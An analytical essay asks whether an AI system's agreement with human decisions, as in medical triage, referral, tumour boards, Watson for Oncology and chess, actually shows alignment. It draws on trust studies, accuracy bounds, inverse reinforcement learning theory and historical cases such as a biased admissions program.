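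| Study | Participants | Correlation of alignment with trust | Variance in trust explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| McVay and colleagues, single attribute | 63 military medical staff | 0.22 | 5% |
| McVay and colleagues, several attributes | 64 military medical staff | 0.23 | 5% |
| Smith and colleagues, recruited through Amazon's MTurk | 45 civilians | 0.22 | 5% |
| Smith and colleagues, recruited through Reddit | 218 civilians | 0.15 | 2% |

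The last column is the square of the correlation, so about 95% of the variation in trust ratings was associated with something other than alignment, such as how trusting a person is in general. The estimates are also uncertain. Even if the 256 ratings behind the 0.23 correlation were independent, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.11 to 0.34, and the ratings are not fully independent because each person gave several.

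Alignment explains little of the variance in trust but decides 85% of the choices. Both results can be true because people differ in how much they trust systems in general. A trusting person may give every system four out of five and a suspicious person may give every system two, which weakens the correlation. When someone compares two systems side by side, their general level of trust applies to both, so a slight preference is enough to settle the choice. The forced choice is probably the better guide to which of two systems a medic would pick.

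The 85% preference for one AI system over another is a poor guide to whether the medic would delegate at all, because the forced choice didn't allow "neither" as an answer. McVay and colleagues also do not define "delegators", so the 85% may not cover every participant. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* describes the programme's goal as raising the share of human decisions that people delegate to AI from 60% to 85%, which is a different quantity from the 85% preference.

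The civilian pilot's trust survey included statements about whether the decision-maker's approach matched the participant's. Someone who has just watched a decision-maker choose as they did will naturally agree with such statements, so the questionnaire itself may account for part of the correlation. Smith and colleagues also varied whether participants saw explanations for the decisions. They suggest that explanations help most when the person and the system already agree, but their test of that combination found no effect distinguishable from chance.

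*Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems*, a journal article by Summerville, de Visser and colleagues (October 2025), adds some support. According to *We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods to Mirror Human Reasoning* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), it found that online participants and military triage experts were both more willing to trust and delegate to systems they perceived as deciding the way they would. The 2025 article shares several authors with the McVay study, so it is not an independent replication. British trials have used a similar design. In UK Defence Journal's account, *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions*, medics judged a "lead medic" whose decisions either mirrored or diverged from their own preferences, and learned only afterwards that it was an AI. Hiding this keeps medics' attitudes to AI from affecting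 their answers, but medics in the field would know they were dealing with an AI and might delegate less.

I would put the overall finding modestly: people somewhat prefer a decision-maker who shares their priorities.

### Matching reasons as well as choices

Keswani and colleagues argue that matching people's choices is not enough, because many people also want an AI delegate to reason as they would if they had enough time and information, and to report its reasoning truthfully. They surveyed 150 people in the United States about three kinds of AI. The first could not explain how it reached its output. The second explained itself accurately but reasoned in an unfamiliar way. The third also explained itself, and its reasoning mirrored that of "a thoughtful, informed person".

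Assuming equal accuracy, about 87% of participants could imagine preferring the human-like reasoner in some situation. Across 16 specific tasks, a statistically significant majority preferred it for five, including advice on moral dilemmas, bail decisions and choosing military targets. More people preferred the machine-like reasoner for investment risk and credit card fraud, and the one that could not explain itself for weather forecasts and scheduling. People therefore seem to want familiar reasoning most where values matter most, which is also where the case for using agreement as a measure is strongest.

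The survey is weaker evidence for matching a particular person's reasons, because "a thoughtful, informed person" need not be the participant and may well be someone who makes decisions the way the participant would like to. Over half the participants also considered it essential or very desirable that an AI correct their own systematic errors, which would require it to disagree with some of their decisions. Participants rated how much five qualities would affect trust, on a scale from 0 to 5, in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. The rating for making the same decisions as the participant rose by 0.37 points from low to high stakes, the smallest increase of the five, while the rating for correcting the participant's errors rose by 0.76.

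The argument for matching reasons does not depend on the survey. Keswani and colleagues point out that developers often model a person's choices as a weighted sum of the relevant factors, but many people in interviews described rules with thresholds. For example, a doctor might never give a kidney to a patient whose life expectancy is below a certain level. A weighted sum might reproduce nearly all her past choices and still pick a patient below her threshold who scored highly on everything else. She would see this as breaking her rule, and she could not have foreseen it from the high agreement rate. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* addresses this with a method for learning decision rules that better resemble how people think.

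People also tolerate some mismatches more than others. Keswani and colleagues describe research in which medics were willing to delegate to colleagues who took more or less personal risk than they did, within professional limits. But medics who ignored group membership were often unwilling to delegate to colleagues who favoured their own group. An average alignment score counts small departures on either attribute equally, so it would not show which one makes a medic refuse to delegate.

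### Trust without correctness

If alignment predicted trust perfectly, the referral clinic's doctors would trust System A, which copies their errors, more than System C, which makes no errors.

Experiments also give reason to doubt that people's trust in a system reflects how well they perform with it. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems* (2020), Buçinca and colleagues had people make decisions about nutrition with help from an AI that explained its recommendations. Their ratings of trust and preference did not predict how well they performed on those decisions. The study varied the type of explanation, not how closely the AI matched the user, so it applies to In the Moment only by analogy. The result is still a reason not to treat trust ratings as a measure of quality.

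Sometimes the preference that a system shares with its user should not guide the decision. A medic with a high affiliation focus puts her own unit first, but the First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A system aligned with that medic could earn her trust by breaking this rule as she would.

Defenders of the measure have a good reply to part of this. Unlike the nutrition questions, the hardest triage decisions have no correct answers. If no later result could show which choice was better, it makes little sense to fault trust for failing to predict the result. Delegation in such cases has value apart from the result, because the person who hands over the decision remains answerable for it and can defend it more honestly if the delegate applied her standards.

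But most decisions depend on facts as well as values. An attribute score addresses only the values, and a system that shares the medic's view of thieves perfectly can still be wrong about how long the thief will survive without treatment. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues that a rational person deciding whether to trust an agent weighs how far it shares her values against how accurate its beliefs are and what actions are open to it. On this account, trusting an agent with every problem would require near-perfect alignment of values and complete trust in its beliefs.

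*Classical AI vs. LLMs for Decision-Maker Alignment in Health Insurance Choices* (2025) applied attribute matching to three imagined decision-makers with different risk tolerances. Someone choosing their own insurance bears most of the consequences, so their attitude to risk is a sensible standard for the system to follow. That standard is harder to justify in triage, where the medic's attitudes affect what happens to someone else. McVay and colleagues list a possible use closer to the insurance case, in which a system would bring a patient's own priorities into medical decisions. Researchers would then have to measure the patient's attributes instead of the medic's, and test whether the patient trusts the system.

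## Why can a system match human decisions and still be misaligned?

Suppose a clinic knows how often its clinicians are right and how often a system agrees with them. When each decision has only two options, these two numbers set upper and lower limits on how often the system is right, but the limits are often too far apart to be very useful.

Call the clinicians' accuracy h, the agreement rate a and the system's accuracy s. With two options, the system and the clinicians agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If both are right in a share x of cases, both are wrong in a − x. The clinicians are wrong in 1 − h of cases altogether, so the system is right where they are wrong in (1 − h) − (a − x) of cases. Adding the cases where both are right gives the system's accuracy:

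s = 2x + 1 − h − a

Only x is unknown. It cannot exceed h or a. It also cannot fall below zero or below a + h − 1, since otherwise the clinicians would be wrong more often than 1 − h. The smallest and largest possible values of x give these limits:

|a + h − 1| ≤ s ≤ 1 − |a − h|

In the referral clinic, a and h are both 0.94, which gives a range from 0.88 (System D) to 1.00 (System C). *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020), which introduced error consistency, uses the same relation in reverse to calculate how often two parties' successes and errors can coincide, given their accuracies.

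Once a system agrees with the clinicians more often than they are right, further agreement lowers the highest accuracy it could have. These clinicians are right in 94% of cases. A system that agrees with them 97% of the time could be right in anywhere from 91% to 97% of cases, and one that always agrees is right in exactly 94%.

The limits also hold for decisions with more than two options if each case has one right answer and a + h is more than 1. The best language model in the South Korean tumour-board study matched the board in 72.9% of cases. If the board was right 90% of the time, the model could have been right in between 63% and 83% of cases.

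To get a single figure instead of a range, a researcher can assume that people and systems make their errors independently. The system's accuracy is then (a + h − 1) / (2h − 1). In the clinic, this formula gives 100% for both C and D, which is correct for C but 12 percentage points too high for D. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* describes similar corrections for medical tests, which also require independent errors. Shared errors can make a test look much more accurate than it is. In an invented example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, a test that detects 80% of infections appears to detect 96%, because it tends to miss the same patients as the test used to check it. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) warns that independence is generally not a safe assumption when people supply the reference answers.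 It is least plausible for a system trained on the same clinicians' records, since their errors were part of what it learned.

### A few disagreements can do most of the harm

These limits count every error equally. But if an unnecessary referral does one unit of harm and a missed referral does 20, the clinicians' 30 missed and 30 unnecessary referrals do 630 units of harm. A system that departs from their decisions in only ten cases has an agreement rate of 99%. Referring ten patients whom the clinicians correctly sent home would add 10 units of harm, while sending home ten whom they correctly referred would add 200, an increase of nearly a third.

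The expected harm also depends on how clear the case was. If a patient has a probability q of needing a specialist, sending the patient home does 20q units of harm on average and referring does 1 − q. The two are equal when q is 1/21, or about 4.8%, so the clinic should refer everyone above that level, even though most patients just above it will not need a specialist. Wrongly sending a patient home adds an average of 0.05 units of harm when q is 5% and 11.6 units when q is 60%.

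*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) describes the same kind of threshold for choosing treatments and derives it from the patient's welfare. The paper criticises medical researchers for treating prediction as a goal in itself instead of a step towards choosing a treatment. The same criticism applies to the agreement rate, which ignores the stakes of each decision.

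### One decision, many explanations

Developers could judge a system directly if they knew the right answers and the stakes. They often know neither, so they hope to learn both from human decisions. But a person's decisions depend on mistakes, habits and constraints such as cost, as well as on values and beliefs.

A doctor might send home a patient with a 10% risk of serious disease for several reasons. She may have judged the risk correctly but think referral is worthwhile only above 15%. She may refer anyone above 5% but have put this patient's risk at 3%. She may never refer on a first visit, or the specialist may have no free appointments. The clinic's records look the same in all these cases, but copying her decision respects her values in the first case and repeats her mistake in the second.

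Economists face the same difficulty when they study professionals. *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2024) sets out conditions under which researchers can use the choices of doctors, judges and managers to detect systematic errors in their predictions. Without such conditions, an apparent error may instead reflect an unusual preference.

More data do not remove the problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) considers an observer who already knows what a person would do in every situation. The observer has to infer both a reward function, which scores each possible decision by the person's values, and a planner, which turns those scores into choices and contains all the person's rationality and biases. For any reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour,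 so the observer cannot tell from behaviour alone which reward function is the person's.

Three of these combinations are especially easy to construct. Here they are for the clinic's doctors:

| Planner | What the doctors value | How they choose |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 point for each decision they in fact make, 0 for any other | They pick the option with the highest score |
| Anti-rational | −1 point for each decision they in fact make, 0 for any other | They pick the option with the lowest score |
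| No values | 0 points for everything | They make their usual decisions, whatever the scores |

All three explanations fit every decision the doctors make, as does the ordinary explanation that they value their patients' health and sometimes misjudge how to protect it. A system designed to serve the doctors' values would act very differently depending on which explanation it adopted. It would copy their errors if it adopted the rational planner, but do the opposite of whatever they do if it adopted the anti-rational one. If it assumed the doctors had no values, it would have no reason to prefer any decision. Armstrong and Mindermann add that, without further assumptions, every policy the system could adopt risks at least half the maximum possible regret, where regret is the utility lost compared with the best available policy.

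Choosing the simplest explanation would probably not pick out the realistic one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. Any such program has to contain enough information to reproduce the doctors' behaviour. The explanations in the table need only a few more instructions, so they are among the simplest available. A realistic explanation is probably longer because it also has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is. For example, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of human values and biases would have to include that difference.

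Preferring simple explanations rules out needlessly elaborate ones, but it cannot distinguish a person's values from their exact opposite, because reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program. For example, the explanation that doctors want their patients well and are fairly good at achieving it is about as simple as the explanation that they want their patients ill and are fairly bad at achieving it.

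The result about reversed values holds for any programming language in which a reversal is short to write. The claim that the realistic explanation is more complex than the ones in the table is only a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that people disagree about which choices are rational and sometimes change their minds.

A record of doctors' decisions cannot rule out the explanation that they want their patients ill. We reject it because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions. People often agree about what someone else wants, so they must share many of these assumptions.

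Developers who infer values from behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning, have to write such assumptions into their models. The strongest assumes that people always choose what best serves their values. A common weaker version, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that people make mistakes at random and make costly ones less often:

P(d) ∝ exp(β · U(d))

Here P(d) is the probability of choosing decision d, U(d) is its utility to the person, and β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. If doctors refer a certain type of patient 70% of the time, the formula implies that they value a referral 0.85/β more than no referral. If the other 30% went without a referral only because the waiting list was full, this estimate reflects a shortage of appointments as well as the doctors' values.

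The assumed model of human behaviour also has to be very nearly correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that very small errors in it can produce very large errors in the inferred values. Even a correct model usually leaves some ambiguity about those values, and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out how much for each of the standard models.

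### The inversion problem

Kleinberg et al. (2023) reach a similar conclusion from psychology in *The Inversion Problem*. They say that developers face an inversion problem when they want to know a mental state, such as a preference or an expert's considered judgement, but have data only on behaviour. They compare this to sonar, where the time a sound takes to return can be used to work out an object's distance only if you know how sound travels through water. Similarly, a developer needs a theory of how preferences lead to choices to infer a preference from a choice.

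One of their examples is an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders more of it. The owner loves Doritos but buys only small bags, because he finishes whatever is in front of him. The pantry orders larger and larger bags. It predicts his eating very well, but he ends up eating far more than he wants to.

The problem is less obvious when the person is an expert. Developers usually train and test algorithms for reading X-rays on what radiologists said about past images. But they want the radiologist's expert judgement, which can differ from what the radiologist said at the time. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning, and know of no algorithm for automating medical judgements that takes fatigue into account.

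A larger archive would help with random slips, which tend to cancel out, but not with errors that most radiologists make in the same direction. The algorithm would only learn those errors more precisely. In baseball, for example, the rules define the strike zone as a rectangle, but umpires enforce something closer to an oval, shorter and wider than the official zone. A robot umpire trained on their calls could agree with them almost perfectly and still be wrong about pitches near the edges.

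Kleinberg et al.'s best evidence comes from an audit of Facebook, which found that its main feed ranked posts by friends of another race or religion lower, although users said they valued those posts equally. The friend-suggestion feature, which people use more deliberately, did not show the same pattern. This fits the theory that quick, automatic choices misrepresent what people want on reflection. Kleinberg et al. acknowledge that they have less direct evidence of harm from automating expertise, but they cite a study of knee pain in which clinicians were more likely to overlook physical problems in Black and low-income patients. An algorithm trained on those clinicians' judgements would inherit this bias.

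They suggest partial remedies. A developer could compare quick choices with more deliberate ones, or question a small sample of people carefully and use their answers to correct a much larger data set. A hospital could record how long each radiologist had been working. These steps should bring the data closer to considered judgement. But treating considered judgement as the standard is a normative assumption, and even a well-rested radiologist can be wrong.

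### Why reasons matter in new cases

Many people want an AI to share their reasons as well as their choices. This also matters in practice, because decision-makers who agree for different reasons can disagree when circumstances change.

A clinic's doctors might stop referring patients with moderate back pain because the specialist has a year-long waiting list. A system trained on their records would learn that moderate back pain does not call for a referral. The doctors and the system would agree perfectly until the clinic hired a second specialist. The doctors would then start referring these patients again, but the system would still recommend against it.

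Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win money and believe, based on the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is even stronger than hers. Either of these opposite aims would lead her to call. If Alice could see Bob's cards, we could infer her aim from her choice, provided we assume that she acts on it.

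Geirhos and colleagues report a real case of this. People and image-recognition networks were both about 96% accurate on ordinary photographs. The researchers also tested them on altered images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Ten people identified the object by its shape 62% to 86% of the time, while the networks did so only 12% to 27% of the time. The networks had mostly relied on texture. In ordinary photographs, shape and texture indicate the same object, so this difference had hardly affected the scores.

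Those networks are old, but *LAION-C* (2025) still found error consistency of only 0.15 to 0.45, on a scale with a maximum of 1, between people and newer vision models. High agreement also doesn't require a shared method. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) calculates that two observers who are each right 95% of the time and make errors independently are both right or both wrong in 90.5% of cases.

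Different reasoning is sometimes harmless. Geirhos and colleagues point out that Quicksort and Mergesort sort a list in different ways but always produce the same result. A difference in reasoning matters only if it changes the decision in some case the system will meet. An agreement rate can miss such a difference because it covers only the cases in the test.

### Disagreements that are not errors

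A system can also disagree with human decisions and still be aligned. This can happen when two options are almost equally good, as with a patient whose risk is just above the clinic's threshold, or when reasonable people weigh the consequences differently. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give the example of a traveller who has some symptoms of a dangerous disease but no test result. Whether to quarantine the traveller depends on how someone weighs individual freedom against public health.

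Suppose that for 100 of the clinic's 1,000 patients, referring now and waiting a month are both acceptable. A system that differs from the clinicians on 50 of these patients, and on no others, has an agreement rate of 95% without making a mistake. The rate would also be 95% if the system differed only on 50 patients for whom the clinicians' decisions were clearly correct.

The arithmetic at the start of the section assumed one right answer per case. If two parties can disagree and both be right, disagreement no longer limits how many cases the system can get right. If every decision by the South Korean board was acceptable, the model that matched it in 72.9% of cases made an acceptable decision in at least those cases, and possibly in all cases. High agreement with good decision-makers is therefore evidence that the system decided the tested cases well, but low agreement is hard to interpret.

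Developers could abuse this argument by calling every inconvenient disagreement acceptable. Tests that allow several right answers prevent this if an independent reviewer lists those answers before seeing the system's output.

### How much agreement can show

With more information, the same agreement rate becomes much better evidence. Let r be the share of the clinicians' errors that the system repeats. For decisions with two options and one right answer, its accuracy is then:

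s = a + (1 − h)(1 − 2r)

In the clinic, this gives an accuracy of 100% if the system repeats none of the clinicians' errors, 97% if it repeats a quarter of them and 88% if it repeats them all. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves a related result that also covers decisions with more than two options. A system's accuracy is at least as high as its agreement rate if, when the human answer is wrong, the system is more likely to be right than to repeat that answer. System C meets this condition, but System D does not. The clinic can therefore learn a lot without knowing the right answer for every patient, but it has to find and examine some of its own errors.

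Agreement can also be evidence about values. Laidlaw and Russell study a person who makes yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty, such as an emergency doctor deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack. If the doctor treats every patient whose risk is above some threshold, the threshold shows how she weighs a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment. A researcher who knows each patient's risk, given the information the doctor had, can find the threshold from her decisions. The number of decisions needed is at most:

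m = log(2/δ) / (p_c · ε)

Here ε is the precision wanted, δ is the acceptable chance of missing it, and p_c measures how many patients have risks close to the threshold. Suppose 1% of the clinic's patients have risks within one percentage point above the threshold and another 1% have risks within one point below it. Then 369 decisions are enough to locate the threshold to within one point with 95% confidence. If the threshold were estimated at 4.8%, this would imply that the doctors consider a missed referral about 16 to 26 times as bad as an unnecessary one. Running the same calculation on the system's decisions would show whether it makes a similar trade-off.

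Clear-cut cases don't help with this estimate. Nobody would quarantine a traveller whose perfectly accurate test was negative, however much or little they valued freedom. Clear-cut cases also inflate the agreement rate. If 800 of the clinic's 1,000 patients were clear-cut and System C's 60 disagreements were all among the other 200, it agreed with the clinicians on only 70% of the difficult cases. Decisions near the threshold are the most informative about values, but they are also where a wrong choice does the least harm. A test of whether a system shares people's values therefore needs many borderline cases, whereas a test for serious harm needs cases where one option is much worse.

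Laidlaw and Russell show that researchers can still recover the doctor's trade-off if she ignores some of the available information, for instance by looking only at blood pressure and heart rate. If they don't know what she ignores, they need more decisions and a further technical assumption. If they assume only that she is close to optimal, they can't recover the trade-off, however many decisions they observe.

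Some real settings come close to meeting these conditions. *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill* (2020) studied doctors who had to decide whether to prescribe antibiotics before test results arrived. The results came days later whether or not the doctor had prescribed, so the researchers could separate the doctors' skill at recognising infections from their willingness to prescribe.

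The strength of the evidence also depends on which alternatives the test can rule out. Suppose a system that shares the clinicians' aims would match them in 90% of difficult cases, and a system with some particular other aim would match them in 60%. If a system matches them in 18 of 20 such cases, and the cases are independent, the odds that it shares their aims rather than having the other aim rise by a factor of about 90. But the system that learned not to refer patients with back pain and a system that accounted for the waiting list would both have matched the doctors in every case before the second specialist arrived, so no number of cases from that period could have distinguished them.

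## Where agreement has been compared with results, did it track them?

Researchers have measured agreement with human decisions far more often than they have checked it against results. In cancer medicine, they have published many agreement rates but very little evidence on whether patients did better. Chess, Go and simulated driving are more informative, because researchers can count a program's wins or crashes.

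### What counted as a match for Watson

Watson for Oncology's measured agreement with tumour boards depended heavily on which of its categories researchers counted. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) pooled nine studies of 2,463 patients in China, India and South Korea. Watson "recommended" the board's treatment for 52.7% of them. In the seven studies that gave a full breakdown, covering 1,738 patients, Watson rated 55% of the boards' treatments "recommended", 29% "for consideration" and 10% "not recommended", and did not offer the other 6%. The agreement rate in those seven studies is therefore 55% if only "recommended" counts, or 84% if "for consideration" counts too. *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer* (Kim, Woo and colleagues, 2019) found that including "for consideration" raised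 the rate from 46.4% to 87.0% at one South Korean hospital.

Two other conventions made high scores easier to reach. Watson could list several treatments for one patient, and a match with any of them counted as agreement, so a dangerous option listed alongside the board's choice did not lower the score. Some studies also left out patients whose cases Watson did not cover. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2020) excluded 63 stomach cancer patients for this reason and reported 54.5% agreement among the remaining 235. Counting the 63 as mismatches would have lowered the rate to about 43%.

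Agreement also varied between cancers. Under the looser rule, Zhou and colleagues found 89% for breast cancer and 58% for stomach cancer. Much of the variation came from differences in local practice. Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, had trained Watson, and it did not offer a drug combination that Chinese doctors often use for stomach cancer. Fifty-five of Tian and colleagues' patients received it. If Watson had offered the combination, agreement would have been 77.9% instead of 54.5%. In a Chinese lung cancer study that Zhou and colleagues discuss, adding two locally used drugs would have raised agreement from 65.8% to 93.2%.

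Cost also affected which treatment patients received. Kim and colleagues describe patients who received older chemotherapy because the national insurance did not cover regorafenib, the drug that Watson and the board had both recommended. A study that compares Watson's recommendations with the treatment given would record a mismatch for these patients, even though Watson and the board agreed.

Training at one hospital may also have affected Watson's agreement with American doctors. McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, compared Watson with three breast cancer specialists in New Jersey. The one who had worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering chose Watson's "recommended" option 84% of the time, compared with 75% for the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

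### Were Watson's recommendations any good?

In the most useful test of Watson, oncologists judged its recommendations without knowing where they came from. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) paired Watson's options with the treatments that doctors at a Bangkok hospital had chosen. The two were identical in 166 of 313 pairs, and a panel of the hospital's oncologists rated the other 147.

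| Panel's verdict on the non-identical pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both acceptable | 53 |
| Only the doctors' treatment acceptable | 47 |
| Only Watson's option acceptable | 19 |
| Neither acceptable | 28 |

Watson and the doctors chose identical treatments in 53% of pairs. Assuming those treatments were all acceptable, Watson's choice was acceptable in 76% of pairs and the doctors' in 85%. The agreement rate therefore considerably understated Watson's quality, though the doctors still did better. In nearly a fifth of the disagreements, neither choice was acceptable.

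The panel's standard was narrow, since "acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices. Nobody reviewed the identical pairs, so the study could not have revealed mistakes that Watson and the doctors shared. Several authors also worked for IBM.

The panel rejected one of Watson's lung cancer options partly because it included bevacizumab, a drug that can cause bleeding. The best-known example of an unsafe Watson recommendation involves the same drug. In 2018, STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* described internal presentations from IBM's health division. One included a recommendation of chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning against this use. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the recommendation came from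 system testing and did not concern a real patient. The documents contained no report of harm to a patient.

According to STAT, one or two doctors trained Watson for each type of cancer, using invented patients. The number of training cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. One presentation also criticised IBM's concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". Giving Watson credit for any match on a list of options would have had that effect.

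Some research treated agreement with Watson as the goal. McNamara and colleagues showed breast cancer cases to oncologists who specialised in other cancers. The oncologists' choices fell within Watson's two acceptable categories 75.5% of the time before they saw its advice and 95.3% afterwards. McNamara and colleagues describe this as an improvement in treatment decisions, but they measured it against Watson's own advice, so the increase shows reliance on Watson rather than better decisions.

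### Did patients live longer when Watson agreed?

Tian and colleagues compared agreement with survival. Patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice survived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. After adjustment for cancer stage and two features of the tumour, the death rate in the matched group was still about 63% lower.

This is weaker evidence for Watson than it looks, because every patient received the treatment that the doctors chose. The study never observed what happened when doctors followed Watson's advice over their own. The size of the difference is also suspicious. About half of the mismatched patients received the Chinese drug combination, which Tian and colleagues consider similarly safe and effective. If they are right, the choice of drugs cannot explain much of the gap for those patients.

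Similarly, in a study of 250 bowel cancer patients in Shanghai, Watson agreed with the board in 91% of cases, and those patients survived longer. Aikemu, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, suggest that the other patients did worse largely because they were older and had more complicated disease. Such confounding, where the compared groups differ from the start, is hard to remove from past records.

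*Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma* used a national liver cancer registry to compare patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT-4o's advice with patients whose treatment did not. A hazard ratio below 1 means that the matched patients died at a lower rate.

| Stage of liver cancer | Hazard ratio for matched patients |
|---|---|
| A (early) | 0.63 |
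| B (intermediate) | 1.09 |
| C (advanced) | 2.27 |
| All patients | 0.95 |

Agreement was associated with longer survival in early disease but much shorter survival in advanced disease, a difference that the overall figure of 0.95 does not show. The model's advice may have been worse for advanced cancer. Alternatively, doctors may have departed from standard treatment mainly for patients fit enough to tolerate more aggressive treatment, who would have lived longer anyway.

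### Language models and tumour boards

Studies of language models in tumor boards rarely analyze survival. *Applications of large language models in tumor boards* (Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 studies with 3,845 patient cases. Of these studies, 29 compared a model's advice with a board's decision, but the review mentions a survival analysis in only one. Agreement reached 94% for breast cancer but was 20% to 60% for complex cases of sarcoma, a group of rare cancers. In brain cancer, one model agreed with experts on clear cases but tended to recommend too much treatment in borderline ones.

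As with Watson, the rates depend on what counts as a match. *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* compared two small models with a board on 17 patients. Google's gemma-3-12b agreed with the board on whether to aim for a cure or symptom relief in 94% of cases, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did in 59%. Gemma agreed on the specific first treatment in 35% of cases, and gpt-oss in 41%.

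Sometimes a very simple rule would score almost as well as a model. Jo and colleagues report that their South Korean board chose chemotherapy for 77 of its 107 patients. Recommending chemotherapy for every patient would therefore have produced 72.0% agreement, compared with 72.9% for the best model's first answers.

Agreement seems to separate very weak models from better ones. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* lists a test on 20 breast cancer cases in which GPT-4 agreed with the board 60% of the time, compared with 35% to 50% for the older GPT-3.5 and 20% for Google's Bard. Konzmann and colleagues also found that studies of GPT-3.5 reported lower agreement and more invented information than later studies of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Agreement therefore tracked another sign of quality in these studies, although neither is a patient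 outcome.

### Copies that beat the experts

A system that copies an expert can be more accurate than the expert, as Lewis Goldberg showed in *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). Twenty-nine clinical psychologists had read 861 patients' personality test results and judged whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of test scores that best predicted that psychologist's judgements. On average, these sums predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly better than the psychologists did.

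The copies were better because a formula treats identical cases identically, while an expert may not. Suppose an expert's judgements are a formula plus random slips, and the slips have nothing to do with the outcome. Then:

r(expert, outcome) = r(expert, formula) · r(formula, outcome)

If an expert's judgements correlate at 0.8 with her own formula, and the formula correlates at 0.5 with the outcome, her judgements correlate at only 0.4 with the outcome. A developer who wanted a copy of her judgement to match her more closely than 0.8 would have to reproduce her slips in applying the formula.

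Robyn Dawes collected several such comparisons in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He also tested formulas with random weights, choosing only whether each factor should count for or against. The figures are correlations with the actual outcome.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Copies of the judges | Random weights | Weights fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
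| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Students' grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.38 |

The copies beat the judges every time, but formulas with random weights did about as well as the copies or better. The judges' knowledge of which factors mattered, and in which direction, was valuable, but their sense of how much each factor mattered was not. Copying removed the judges' random errors but kept their poor weights, so formulas fitted to outcomes did better than the copies.

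### The selection program at St George's

A program that copies human decisions also copies any error people make consistently, including an unjust one. St George's Hospital Medical School in London used a computer program to decide which applicants to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, had studied how the school's selectors made these decisions and written the program to reproduce them. Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson described the case in *A Blot on the Profession* (*BMJ*, 1988). The program's gradings had a correlation of 90% to 95% with those of the selection panel, and by 1982 it was screening all the initial applications.

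The program gave women and applicants with non-European names lower scores. Britain's Commission for Racial Equality investigated and found the school guilty of discrimination. As many as 60 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their sex or race. Lowry and Macpherson point out that the program reflected a bias already present in the selectors' decisions rather than introducing a new one.

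The program was compared with selectors who also discriminated by sex and race, so its high correlation with their decisions could not reveal the discrimination. A program that ignored sex and race would have agreed with the selectors less.

### Chess and Go

In chess, researchers can measure both how often a program chooses a human's move and how well it plays. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020), McIlroy-Young, Sen, Kleinberg and Anderson found that the program that best matched amateurs' moves was not the strongest player. They trained nine versions of this program, called Maia, each on the online games of amateurs at a particular level. At its best, Maia predicted just over half of the players' moves. Stockfish and Leela, engines that can beat any human, matched no more than about 46%, even when the researchers used weakened versions.

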